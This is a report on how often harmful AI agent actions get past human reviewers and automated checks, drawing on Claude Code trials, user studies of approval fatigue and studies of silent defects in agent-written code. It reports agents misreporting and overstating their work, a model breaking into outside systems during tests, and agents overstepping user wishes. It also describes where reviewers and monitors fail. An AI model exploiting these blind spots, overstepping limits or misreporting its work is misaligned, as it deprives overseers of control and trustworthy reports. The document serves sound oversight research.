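# Which dangerous AI actions would look harmless to a competent human reviewer

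## What it means for a harmful action to pass review

Human review is a safeguard in which a person inspects what an AI system has done, or is about to do, and can reject or correct it. The European Union's AI Act requires it for systems that the law classes as high-risk, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that many fields now regard it as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. Review depends on the person noticing when something is wrong, so it matters how often a harmful action would look harmless to a competent reviewer. This question arises in computer security and persuasion. It also arises when an AI system sabotages research, making the work fail or mislead while appearing to do it properly, or slowly gains influence, meaning access, resources or sway over decisions beyond what its task needs.

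The question is pressing because reviewers now have so much to inspect. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) contrasts chatbots, which mostly respond to queries, with agents, which turn a goal into a plan and act on it across websites, files and programs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Each instruction from a user set off around ten actions on average, sometimes more than a hundred, along with some 2,400 words of output. A typical session had about four such rounds, so reviewing everything would mean checking very roughly forty actions and nearly 10,000 words. Experts, who are best placed to judge the work, also had the most to review, since each of their instructions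 set off about twelve actions, compared with about five for novices.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents generate intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them, and that checking only the final output does not reliably catch errors. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that close oversight can undo an agent's main benefit, which is that it works on its own.

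### The terms

A reviewer is a person who inspects an action or a piece of work and can reject or correct it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) uses four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A competent reviewer also has the ordinary skill of the job, that of a working programmer for code or a qualified referee for a scientific paper, though nobody's skill covers everything that might matter.

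In step-by-step review, the reviewer judges each action on its own, usually before it takes effect. In the standard case, a coding agent proposes a command and waits for the user to approve or reject it.

The catch rate is the share of harmful items that reviewers flag, and the miss rate is the share they let through. A false alarm is a harmless item that a reviewer flags as harmful. A catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer who flags every item will catch all the harmful ones. The base rate is the share of all reviewed items that are harmful.

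To count what reviewers miss, experimenters need to know what there was to find, so they deliberately add flaws, called planted defects, to the material. Anthropic did this in a trial described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), where one approval prompt in each of 1,053 testers' sessions showed a dangerous command.

### Four reasons for an approval

An approval log doesn't record why someone approved an action. If the action was harmful, there are at least four possible reasons.

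A harmful action may pass review because the reviewer didn't look at it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many users click by reflex. When Claude presents a whole plan for approval, users reject 39%. The difference may mean that people review plans more carefully, but most commands are safe and should be approved, and people also reject plans for reasons of taste unrelated to danger.

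A reviewer may also look at an action but lack the knowledge to see the problem. A car owner reads a garage's estimate line by line and signs it, unaware that one of the parts does not fit that model. Another mechanic would have noticed. Specialists have the same problem at the edge of their field. Mitchell and colleagues mention experienced programmers who rely too heavily on an agent when they work in an unfamiliar programming language.

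Sometimes even a knowledgeable reviewer cannot judge an action, because the material under review does not contain the necessary information. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which twelve employees of a technology firm asked an agent whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. In six attempts, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of those three worked out the correct answer. Careful reading could reveal that the agent had guessed, but checking the guess required the aquarium's price list.

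Finally, the reviewer may have seen a step that was acceptable alone and harmful only as part of a pattern. One plant pot left in a shared hallway is not worth a complaint, but twenty can block the way. Gaube and colleagues observe that some signs of trouble in AI systems appear only in aggregate. They propose a separate layer of oversight in which people examine data from days or weeks of operation rather than single outputs.

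An action that nobody read did not pass review because it looked harmless. A harmful action looks harmless when the reviewer reads it but lacks the knowledge or the facts to recognize the harm, or when no single step contains the harm. These cases need different remedies. Fewer interruptions would help the user who clicks by reflex but not the cook, who needs a test. A better-trained reviewer would catch the wrong car part but would still approve every plant pot, and would be right to do so.

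When a reviewer's attention lapses, it can be hard to say whether they looked at an action. Radiologists use eye tracking to classify similar misses. In a search error, the gaze never comes near the target; in a recognition error, it rests there briefly and moves on; and in a decision error, the radiologist studies the spot and misjudges it. *Errors in visual search* (Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, 2024) describes this scheme and says that perhaps 70% of the lesions radiologists miss on mammograms are visible once someone points to them. Pointing is a rough test for the review of AI actions too. If a competent reviewer still sees nothing wrong after someone points to the action, it really does look harmless. The test is generous to reviewers because pointing also tells them that there is something to find.

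### When harm is rare

Suppose reviewers check a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. They catch half of the harmful actions and wrongly flag 3% of the harmless ones.

- Harmful actions refused: 100 × 0.5 = 50
- Harmless actions refused: 999,900 × 0.03 = 29,997
- Share of refusals that concern real harm: 50 ÷ 30,047, or about 1 in 600

If the reviewers caught all 100 harmful actions, the share of flagged actions that are harmful would rise only to about 1 in 300. Cutting false alarms from 3% to 0.3% would raise it to about 1 in 60, even if reviewers still caught only half the harmful actions. Among approved actions, about 1 in 19,400 is harmful, compared with 1 in 10,000 before review, so an approved action is about half as likely to be harmful as an unreviewed one.

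The real counterpart of the 3% is the share of permission prompts that Claude Code users refuse, although nobody knows how many of those refusals were mistaken. Real base rates are harder to find. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three, or one in 47,000, in which the model had broken into real computer systems. This rate is weak evidence about everyday use because Anthropic had deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards for these runs, as its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's automated monitor for its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in tens of millions of runs, and that staff testing the system set off many of these alerts. Neither figure is directly comparable with a rate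 of harmful actions, because a run contains many actions and an alert doesn't always mean harm, but both suggest that a base rate of 1 in 10,000 actions is high, if anything.

When harmful actions are rarer, a refusal is even less likely to concern one. If 10 actions in a million were harmful and the other numbers stayed the same, about one refusal in 6,000 would concern real harm. Reviewers who learn that their refusals almost never matter have a reason to stop refusing, apart from the effect of rarity on their attention.

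### When harm takes several steps

If a harmful plan needs several actions, the reviewer gets several chances to catch it. Suppose a plan has five steps, each objectionable in itself, and the reviewer catches any given step only 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five steps pass is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Even this poor reviewer would catch at least one step in about two plans out of three, but that result depends heavily on the assumption of independence.

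Misses are independent if overlooking one step does not change the chance of overlooking another. Misses by a single reviewer are usually not independent, because their causes persist across steps. A reviewer who cannot read the programming language at step one will still be unable to read it at step five. Fatigue also lasts for more than one prompt, as does trust in an agent that has done well all morning.

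This greatly changes the chance that all five steps pass. If half of all reviewers cannot recognise this kind of harm and the other half miss each step 60% of the time, the average miss rate per step is still 80%, but the chance that all five pass is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6⁵, or about 54%. If each reviewer instead catches either every step or none, with the same average miss rate, the chance is 80%, and reviewing the four extra steps does not make detection more likely.

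Li and colleagues measured this kind of dependence in a simple setting. Participants searched for a letter T among many Ls, and each display appeared twice, mixed in with hundreds of others. If misses are random, someone who misses 20% of targets in each round should miss 4% both times, because the two miss rates multiply. If the display determines which targets are missed, they should miss the same 20% both times. With crisp letters on a plain grey background, misses were almost entirely random. With letters of varying contrast on a noisy background, roughly like the texture of a mammogram, the results fell between the two predictions, and people tended to miss the faint targets again.

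Some of those repeated misses can be prevented. In a second paper, *Errors in visual search*, Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025) tracked people's eyes and found that a box around every letter reduced misses of the faintest targets, mainly because people looked at places they had otherwise skipped. Searching for letters is very different from judging an agent's commands, and seeing one picture twice is different from seeing five steps of one plan. Still, the results suggest that it is least safe to assume misses are independent when the harm is hard to see.

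The multiplication doesn't apply to a plan like the plant pots, because it needs a catch rate for each harmful step and no step is harmful. The reviewer will refuse each step about as often as any other harmless action. At a false alarm rate of 3%, all five steps would pass 86% of the time (0.97⁵), and the plan would be stopped by luck the other 14%. Reading each step more closely would not improve on that, because a reviewer who judges the steps one at a time is right to approve each of them.

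### Why no single figure answers "how often"

Planted defects are useful because researchers know how many there are and can calculate the share that reviewers catch. That catch rate is specific to the reviewers, material and instructions used, and changing any of them can change the rate.

A second experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate these. They did not plant errors, but they knew which of an agent's answers were wrong, which serves the same purpose. Twelve technology workers judged finished answers, each shown beside one of three summaries. They judged wrong answers correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked its claims to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The checklist may simply have had the easier errors, because each summary came with different tasks, only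 two of them with wrong answers. Checklists may also work better, since participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and the flowchart emphasized that process.

These participants also knew that their job was to decide whether the answer was correct. In this kind of prompted review, people have been told what kind of problem to look for, so the results do not carry over to someone who approves commands in the middle of other work. Experimenters also plant flaws that they can think of and can score, and an agent's harmful actions may not resemble those flaws in kind or in difficulty. Researchers cannot rely on reviewers' confidence either. In a third study by the same team, a new interface helped people find errors faster without making them meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident than before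 that the agent was right.

Real cases avoid the artificial set-up of an experiment, but they can't be used to calculate a catch rate. That rate is the number of harmful actions caught divided by the total number caught and missed, and nobody has a list of the missed ones. For example, Claude broke into outside computer systems in three cases during tests, the earliest in April 2026. The company reported all three on July 30, after another incident had prompted it to search its records. A count made before that search would have omitted them.

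Statisticians have a method that partly gets around this. Suppose two reviewers search the same records separately. One finds 40 harmful actions, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, so the second reviewer found half of what the first one found. If the second reviewer also found half of all the harmful actions, the total is about 60. The two lists together contain 50, which leaves about 10 undiscovered. This method also assumes that the reviewers' findings are independent. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor had flagged every incident that employees separately reported, as well as others. Taken at face value, that would put the estimated number of undiscovered incidents at zero. But employees report only what seems wrong to them. Actions that looked harmless to both the employees and the monitor would be on neither list, so the estimate would be too low because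 it leaves them out.

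## Approving an agent's commands one at a time

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes Claude Code's manual mode, in which the user must approve most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. New sessions used to start in this mode, but in August 2026 Anthropic began changing the default to one in which a second AI model (the automated check) reviews actions instead of the user and blocks those it classes as dangerous. To support the change, the company measured how well people had been reviewing actions.

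### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired the trial's 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, which they did in an environment built for the purpose. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through the session, the planted command appeared. It was clearly dangerous, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The study changed only the text of the prompt, so approving the command did no damage.

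Testers refused 143 of the commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how many commands only one of the two had stopped, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 |

Human review would have caught only 6 commands that the check allowed, shown in the bottom row. Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. If the testers' misses had been independent of the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that it allowed. Chance alone would rarely produce a shortfall that large, so the commands that got past the check were probably also harder for people to catch.

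Because the true total is known here, these counts can also test the two-list method of estimating undiscovered cases. The two lists of refusals show that testers refused 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the check refused, or 14.6%. If the testers' 143 refusals were also 14.6% of all dangerous commands, the total would be about 978, with 35 on neither list. The actual number on neither list was 110. The estimate left out two thirds of the undiscovered cases, even though every command was meant to be obvious.

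Testers also caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands as their sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. The most likely explanation is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them. However, testers who approve everything quickly also get through more prompts, so careless testers may have been overrepresented among those who reached 50. Fatigue within the session cannot account for most of the misses, since testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

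### Attention rather than disguise

The commands were plainly dangerous, so most of the misses probably did not involve a command that looked harmless. A competent programmer would presumably object as soon as someone pointed to the command. The trial mainly measures whether people were paying attention, and it gives no catch rate for harmful commands that look routine. The same people in the same setting would be unlikely to catch more than 13.6% of those, since someone who approves without reading will approve a subtle command too.

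Some testers may also have lacked the knowledge to see the danger. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text and "paid developers" in a chart caption, and the two jobs require different skills.

The testers were also not protecting their own projects, which probably lowered the catch rate. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. The testers were working in a vendor's practice environment, so they had good reason to be less careful, although knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. But even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own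 projects, they would still miss about 59%.

Anthropic was justifying a product change, so it also had an interest in the result. The trial used plainly dangerous commands, which automated checks are meant to stop, so it probably showed the check at its best. That is more reason to doubt the 89% than the 13.6%.

Surveys by university researchers also suggest that people often pay little attention to what they approve. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that careful review defeated the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

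Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of these, 64% answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a gap that could easily be chance. It was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents (70%) than among those who did not (43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more freely. All these figures are self-reported and, if anything, probably understate how often developers approve actions without close review.

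Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point turned prompts off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often.

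When real accidents are used as evidence about review, it matters whether anyone looked at the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the action was approved automatically, so nobody had looked at it. In 31, the prompt told the user too little. A few reports fall into both groups.

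### Commands and plans

Claude Code users reject plans far more often than commands, but that alone doesn't show that review should move from commands to plans, because the two differ in more ways than size.

People object to plans and to individual commands for different reasons. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in while an agent was working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% mentioned a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A wrong direction is easiest to see in a plan, so many of the rejected plans were probably unsuitable rather than dangerous. Salerno and colleagues argue that permission systems should let users say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out an approach.

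Reviewers also get more information when they approve a plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that requests to approve a plan or a file change include the most information, while the typical permission prompt shows a raw command on a single line. We can't tell from the usage data how much of the effect comes from reviewing a larger unit and how much comes from knowing more about it.

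An experiment by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, comes closer to separating them, because it kept the unit fixed and changed only the information. Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Every request concerned a single action, and each volunteer saw one of four displays:

- With a short description of the action, as in an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests.
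- With the exact details of the action as well, they approved 43%.
- With the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps added, they approved 33%.
- With the same facts rearranged around a statement of the action's overall effect, they approved 24%.

People still approved one action at a time, but with the fullest display they missed less than half as many unsafe requests as with the ordinary prompt. Most of the improvement came from the added facts. Rearranging them may have helped further, but the adjusted difference was about 8 percentage points, with a margin of error that includes zero.

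People also refused more of the harmless requests with the last display, 14% compared with 8% with the ordinary prompt, and the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. If each of the forty or so actions in a typical Claude Code session needed approval, reviewing them would take about 22 minutes instead of 11. The statements of overall effect were always correct in the experiment, but in practice software would have to work them out. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built for this detected 89% of the violations in a separate test, and a reviewer would get no warning of the others.

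Even when a reviewer approves a good plan, the agent can go wrong while carrying it out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues concluded that a list of steps detailed enough to reveal errors is too long to read, while a summary of the process can hide them. In one of their sessions, a participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added to a shopping cart, but the cart held only two. Someone who reviews only plans can stop a harmful aim but can't stop a harmful step that the plan never mentioned.

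### Reviewers who expect danger

In a public browser game, players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock and lost points for mistakes. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reported on more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, about ten per run. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats, nearly five times the share that Anthropic's testers caught.

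Players knew that the point of the game was to find threats, which made up about 34% of the commands they saw, yet they missed a third of them. They also caught some threats only by blocking commands indiscriminately. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Haste explains some of the misses, and so does missing information, since the game's author accepts that several prompts were ambiguous without more context. The author also warns that the game was not an academic study.

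In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, each described in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who reviewed every action by hand blocked 60% of these seven and allowed 94% of the necessary actions.

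Yan also tested asking people less often as a remedy for approval fatigue, and found that fewer prompts did not make them stricter. For 44 participants, a model allowed eight harmless actions by itself and asked about the other ten. These participants blocked 54% of the unrequested actions. Another 35 set rules in advance for four kinds of action, which cut their prompts to about eleven. They blocked only 40%, mainly because they had set most of their rules to "ask" and then approved what came up.

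This evidence against the remedy is weaker than it may seem. People spent little more than two minutes on their decisions, which is hardly long enough to get tired. Yan also assigned some late recruits directly to the group that wrote rules, so assignment was not fully random. Some of the unrequested actions were mild enough that a user might have welcomed them, so approving one was not always a failure of review.

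| Study | Reviewers | Harmful or unrequested share | Caught | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 14% | – |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest display | 20 volunteers | 50% | 76% | 14% |
| Yan, every action approved by hand | 34 people outside software | 39% | 60% | 6% |
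| scalex.dev | Players in 40,000 runs | 34% | 66% | – |

The catch rate is by far the lowest in the one study where danger was rare and the reviewers had no particular reason to expect it. Both conditions are also true of everyday use. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that rarity caused the gap, though laboratory work on rare targets makes that plausible.

### How good is the automated check?

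The check's miss rate in the trial was 11% on obvious commands. In a two-week exercise, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it on harder cases by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. On the retest attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic points out that the attacks were designed to find the check's weaknesses, so 7% is not its miss rate in ordinary use.

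Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users were approving 93% of prompts at the time. It also describes an earlier test of the check on 52 real actions in which the company's agent had overstepped what an employee wanted. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Users who read the prompt have an advantage here because they know what they meant. Anthropic accepted that the check was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

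The check also raises few false alarms. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, whereas users refuse about 3% of prompts. Suppose again that 100 actions in a million are harmful. If the check catches 89% of them, about one in 46 of its refusals would stop a harmful action. If people catch 13.6%, about one in 2,200 of their refusals would. The comparison is rough because the rates come from different material and some of the users' refusals were surely justified.

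Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is harder to interpret. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

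Users chose their own mode, and those who chose the automated check may have had different tasks, different habits or better-protected systems. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how readily the safety systems flag sessions in each mode. Suppose that 1,000 manual sessions and 1,000 automatic ones each include 6 with serious harm. If the systems flag 95 of the manual sessions and 250 of the automatic ones, including all 6 harmful sessions in each mode, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally safe. The comparison could also be biased against the automated check, since agents work longer without interruption under it and have more time to do damage. The figures do show that serious, unrequested harm occurred in real sessions where a person was approving actions by hand.

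Early replies to the trial accepted its main finding. The day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison agreed that asking people to confirm every few steps does not make them safe, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that its agent now resists hidden instructions in the material it reads. scalex.dev also welcomed the change. Both would rather limit what an agent can reach, and Anthropic says its own engineers have put the most effort into this.

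If users keep the new default, manual approval resumes only after the check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, although Claude may also ask them directly about a blocked action. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, so their 13.6% result may poorly predict how people respond to a rare prompt that follows a series of blocked actions.

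## Hidden defects in code an agent has written

Anyone who read the dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial would probably have objected to them. Finished code is harder to judge because it can run, pass its tests and still do the wrong thing in a case nobody tried. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of the developers who answered the relevant questions found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents write.

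A silent defect is a flaw in work that passes the checks the reviewer can see. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted such defects in a coding agent's output and watched 36 people work with it.

### Six tasks with an unreliable agent

Each participant completed six short Python tasks, such as working out what a member owes from a list of charges and refunds. The agent wrote one function per task. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before submission, the code had to pass a set of automatic checks, which the instructions described as covering only basic functionality.

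Of the agent's six first versions, two were correct, two had a silent defect, and two had a flaw that made the checks fail, along with a comment pointing it out. Participants did one task of each kind, saw how their three solutions had turned out, and then did three more.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%), meaning they both noticed and fixed them. The catch rate, which counts noticing alone, was 32 of 71 (45%).

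The total depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Eleven or twelve people faced each silent defect, and the share who resolved it ranged from 8% to 75%. The researchers had tested the tasks beforehand but did not expect this spread.

### Checking in the wrong place

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more review than the compulsory checks required, but much of it could not have exposed the defect.

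| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Participant noticed the defect and fixed it | 28 |
| Participant noticed it but did not fix it | 4 |
| Participant's own test exposed it, but they did not realise | 5 |
| Participant never produced evidence of it and missed it | 34 |

In the billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. In 23 cases participants made only general checks, such as rerunning an old example or asking the agent to look over its work. In 40 cases they tested a specific risk suggested by the requirements, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect.

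Participants recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases, so most of these defects did not look harmless once the right output was on the screen. Seeing that output is close to having someone point out the problem, but the result slightly overstates how readily reviewers recognise defects, since a person who thinks of the right test already half suspects the answer. The hard part was thinking of that test. Unlike the family whose agent could not find the aquarium's youth price, these participants had everything they needed in the task description and the code.

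Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference must be time spent on the repair, so the figures don't show that participants would have caught the missed defects with five more minutes of review.

### Confidence is a poor guide

Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to resolve. Their confidence was barely higher when they succeeded, averaging 4.30 for resolved defects and 4.12 for unresolved ones in the first round. Average confidence was 4.08 even on the task where only one person in twelve succeeded. Seeing their first-round results did not make participants' confidence noticeably more accurate in the second round.

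Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point more thorough for the one they resolved. People who generally rated themselves higher did not check more than those who rated themselves lower. A team leader would therefore learn little from comparing two reviewers' ratings, but might learn something when a reviewer says they checked less than usual.

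A larger experiment found the same gap between confidence and detection, though participants had much less to read. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports on 86 Python programmers who each judged ten assertions, short statements in code of what must be true of a function's result. Half the assertions were wrong. Participants rejected only 49% of the wrong assertions, and they also rejected 26% of the correct ones. They reported confidence of about 4 out of 5 for both kinds. They knew their only task was to judge whether a short piece of code was correct, so neither the amount of code nor a failure to look for errors explains the misses.

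Most of the assertions came with a plain-English comment explaining them, but the comments did not improve accuracy overall. Poor comments led to worse judgements than good comments did, yet they raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions, so the experiment is better evidence about reviewers than about current models.

### Skill, feedback and a recent failure

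Programming skill seems to help people resolve silent defects. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, self-described beginners resolved 16.7% of the silent defects they met, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The advanced programmers come closest to a competent reviewer, but the seven of them made only 14 attempts in total, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to nearly four fifths.

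Participants also improved between rounds, catching 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first and 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to make extra checks in the second round, but those checks exposed the defect in 57% of cases, up from 42%. Practice and suspicion may each explain some of the improvement. One participant who had failed a task in the first round concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". The second round therefore resembles prompted review, and the first-round rate is probably a better guide to how often people catch defects without such a warning.

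Even the 28% figure comes from an unusual setting. Two thirds of the agent's first versions were faulty, which should have made people more suspicious than they would be of a good agent at work. But nothing depended on the code, and one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked a serious one more. The functions were also short, whereas the most common difficulty in the survey by Wu and colleagues, mentioned by 55% of developers, was reviewing changes that were large or spread over many files.

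A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but they call the result suggestive. If it holds up, it matters because an agent that usually succeeds will nearly always have done a correct task just before a defective one.

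### When a sensible process supports a wrong answer

One possible remedy is to show reviewers more clearly what the agent did. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this at Microsoft in three studies of 12 people each. Their agent browsed the web to answer questions and complete tasks, so the results may not apply exactly to code.

In the first study, participants used the standard display, a long list of steps with screenshots. They and the agent got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts at the aquarium question, and a wrong result in 5 of 10 attempts to collect a website's tuna recipes. The third study used a new display that built the best checklist from the second study into the list of steps and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Each participant judged four answers with the standard display and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong.

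People who caught an error did so faster with the new display, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. Correct judgements rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants wrongly rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one, and that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Their average confidence when they missed an error rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, though the size of that rise is very uncertain in a sample this small.

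Part of the reason may be that some participants, as in the second study, accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. But an entry such as "read the reviews of each hike" appears in the list whether the agent read the reviews properly or badly. A sensible list of steps is therefore only weak evidence that the agent carried out its method, though it is good evidence that the method was sensible. Reading the steps can still reveal that one is missing. One participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had children, which the question required it to do.

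The checklist had a related weakness. If the agent's log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the researchers put a green tick beside it, because software working from the log would do the same. They suspect the ticks contributed to the false confidence. Participants also tended to check whatever was easiest to confirm, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

Developers take similar shortcuts in their daily work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers. Many assumed the agent had followed its plan. They took passing tests as proof that code was correct, skimmed summaries and changes for anything odd, and trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to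 them a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

Another developer gave the same instructions to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Their agreement helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes. A reviewer who relied on tests alone would have caught none of the silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted, because every one passed the automatic checks.

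The interviews took place in mid-2025, when agents were weaker, and most of these developers gave them small tasks for which a quick look was often enough. Some were stricter, including one who read and approved every line because colleagues would make decisions that relied on that developer's understanding of the code. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having too much to review. That seems fair, but most of these shortcuts miss silent defects.

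### Reports that overstate the work

A developer who does not read the code usually reads the agent's report on it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 such reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding sessions, with the records of those sessions. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the record supported, and 100 contained more than one such claim.

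The researchers also sorted 339 claims that developers had challenged and agents had then withdrawn or corrected. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often alongside real progress. One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done. It had uploaded the result to the wrong place, which the tests did not check, so the change the developer had asked for was still missing.

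The 37% includes minor errors, such as a report that miscounts a to-do list, so it is not a rate of serious harm. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies 16,118 episodes in 20,574 real sessions in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to something it had done. Of these episodes, 23% involved an agent misreporting its own work. Such episodes became less frequent overall during the period studied, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. These figures leave out every false report that a developer believed. The two studies are also not fully independent, because both drew on SWE-chat.

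A laboratory test can count false reports that would otherwise go unnoticed. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review collections of files. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file. In 80% of those runs, or 55% of all runs, it gave a misleading report, either claiming a complete review or not mentioning the gap.

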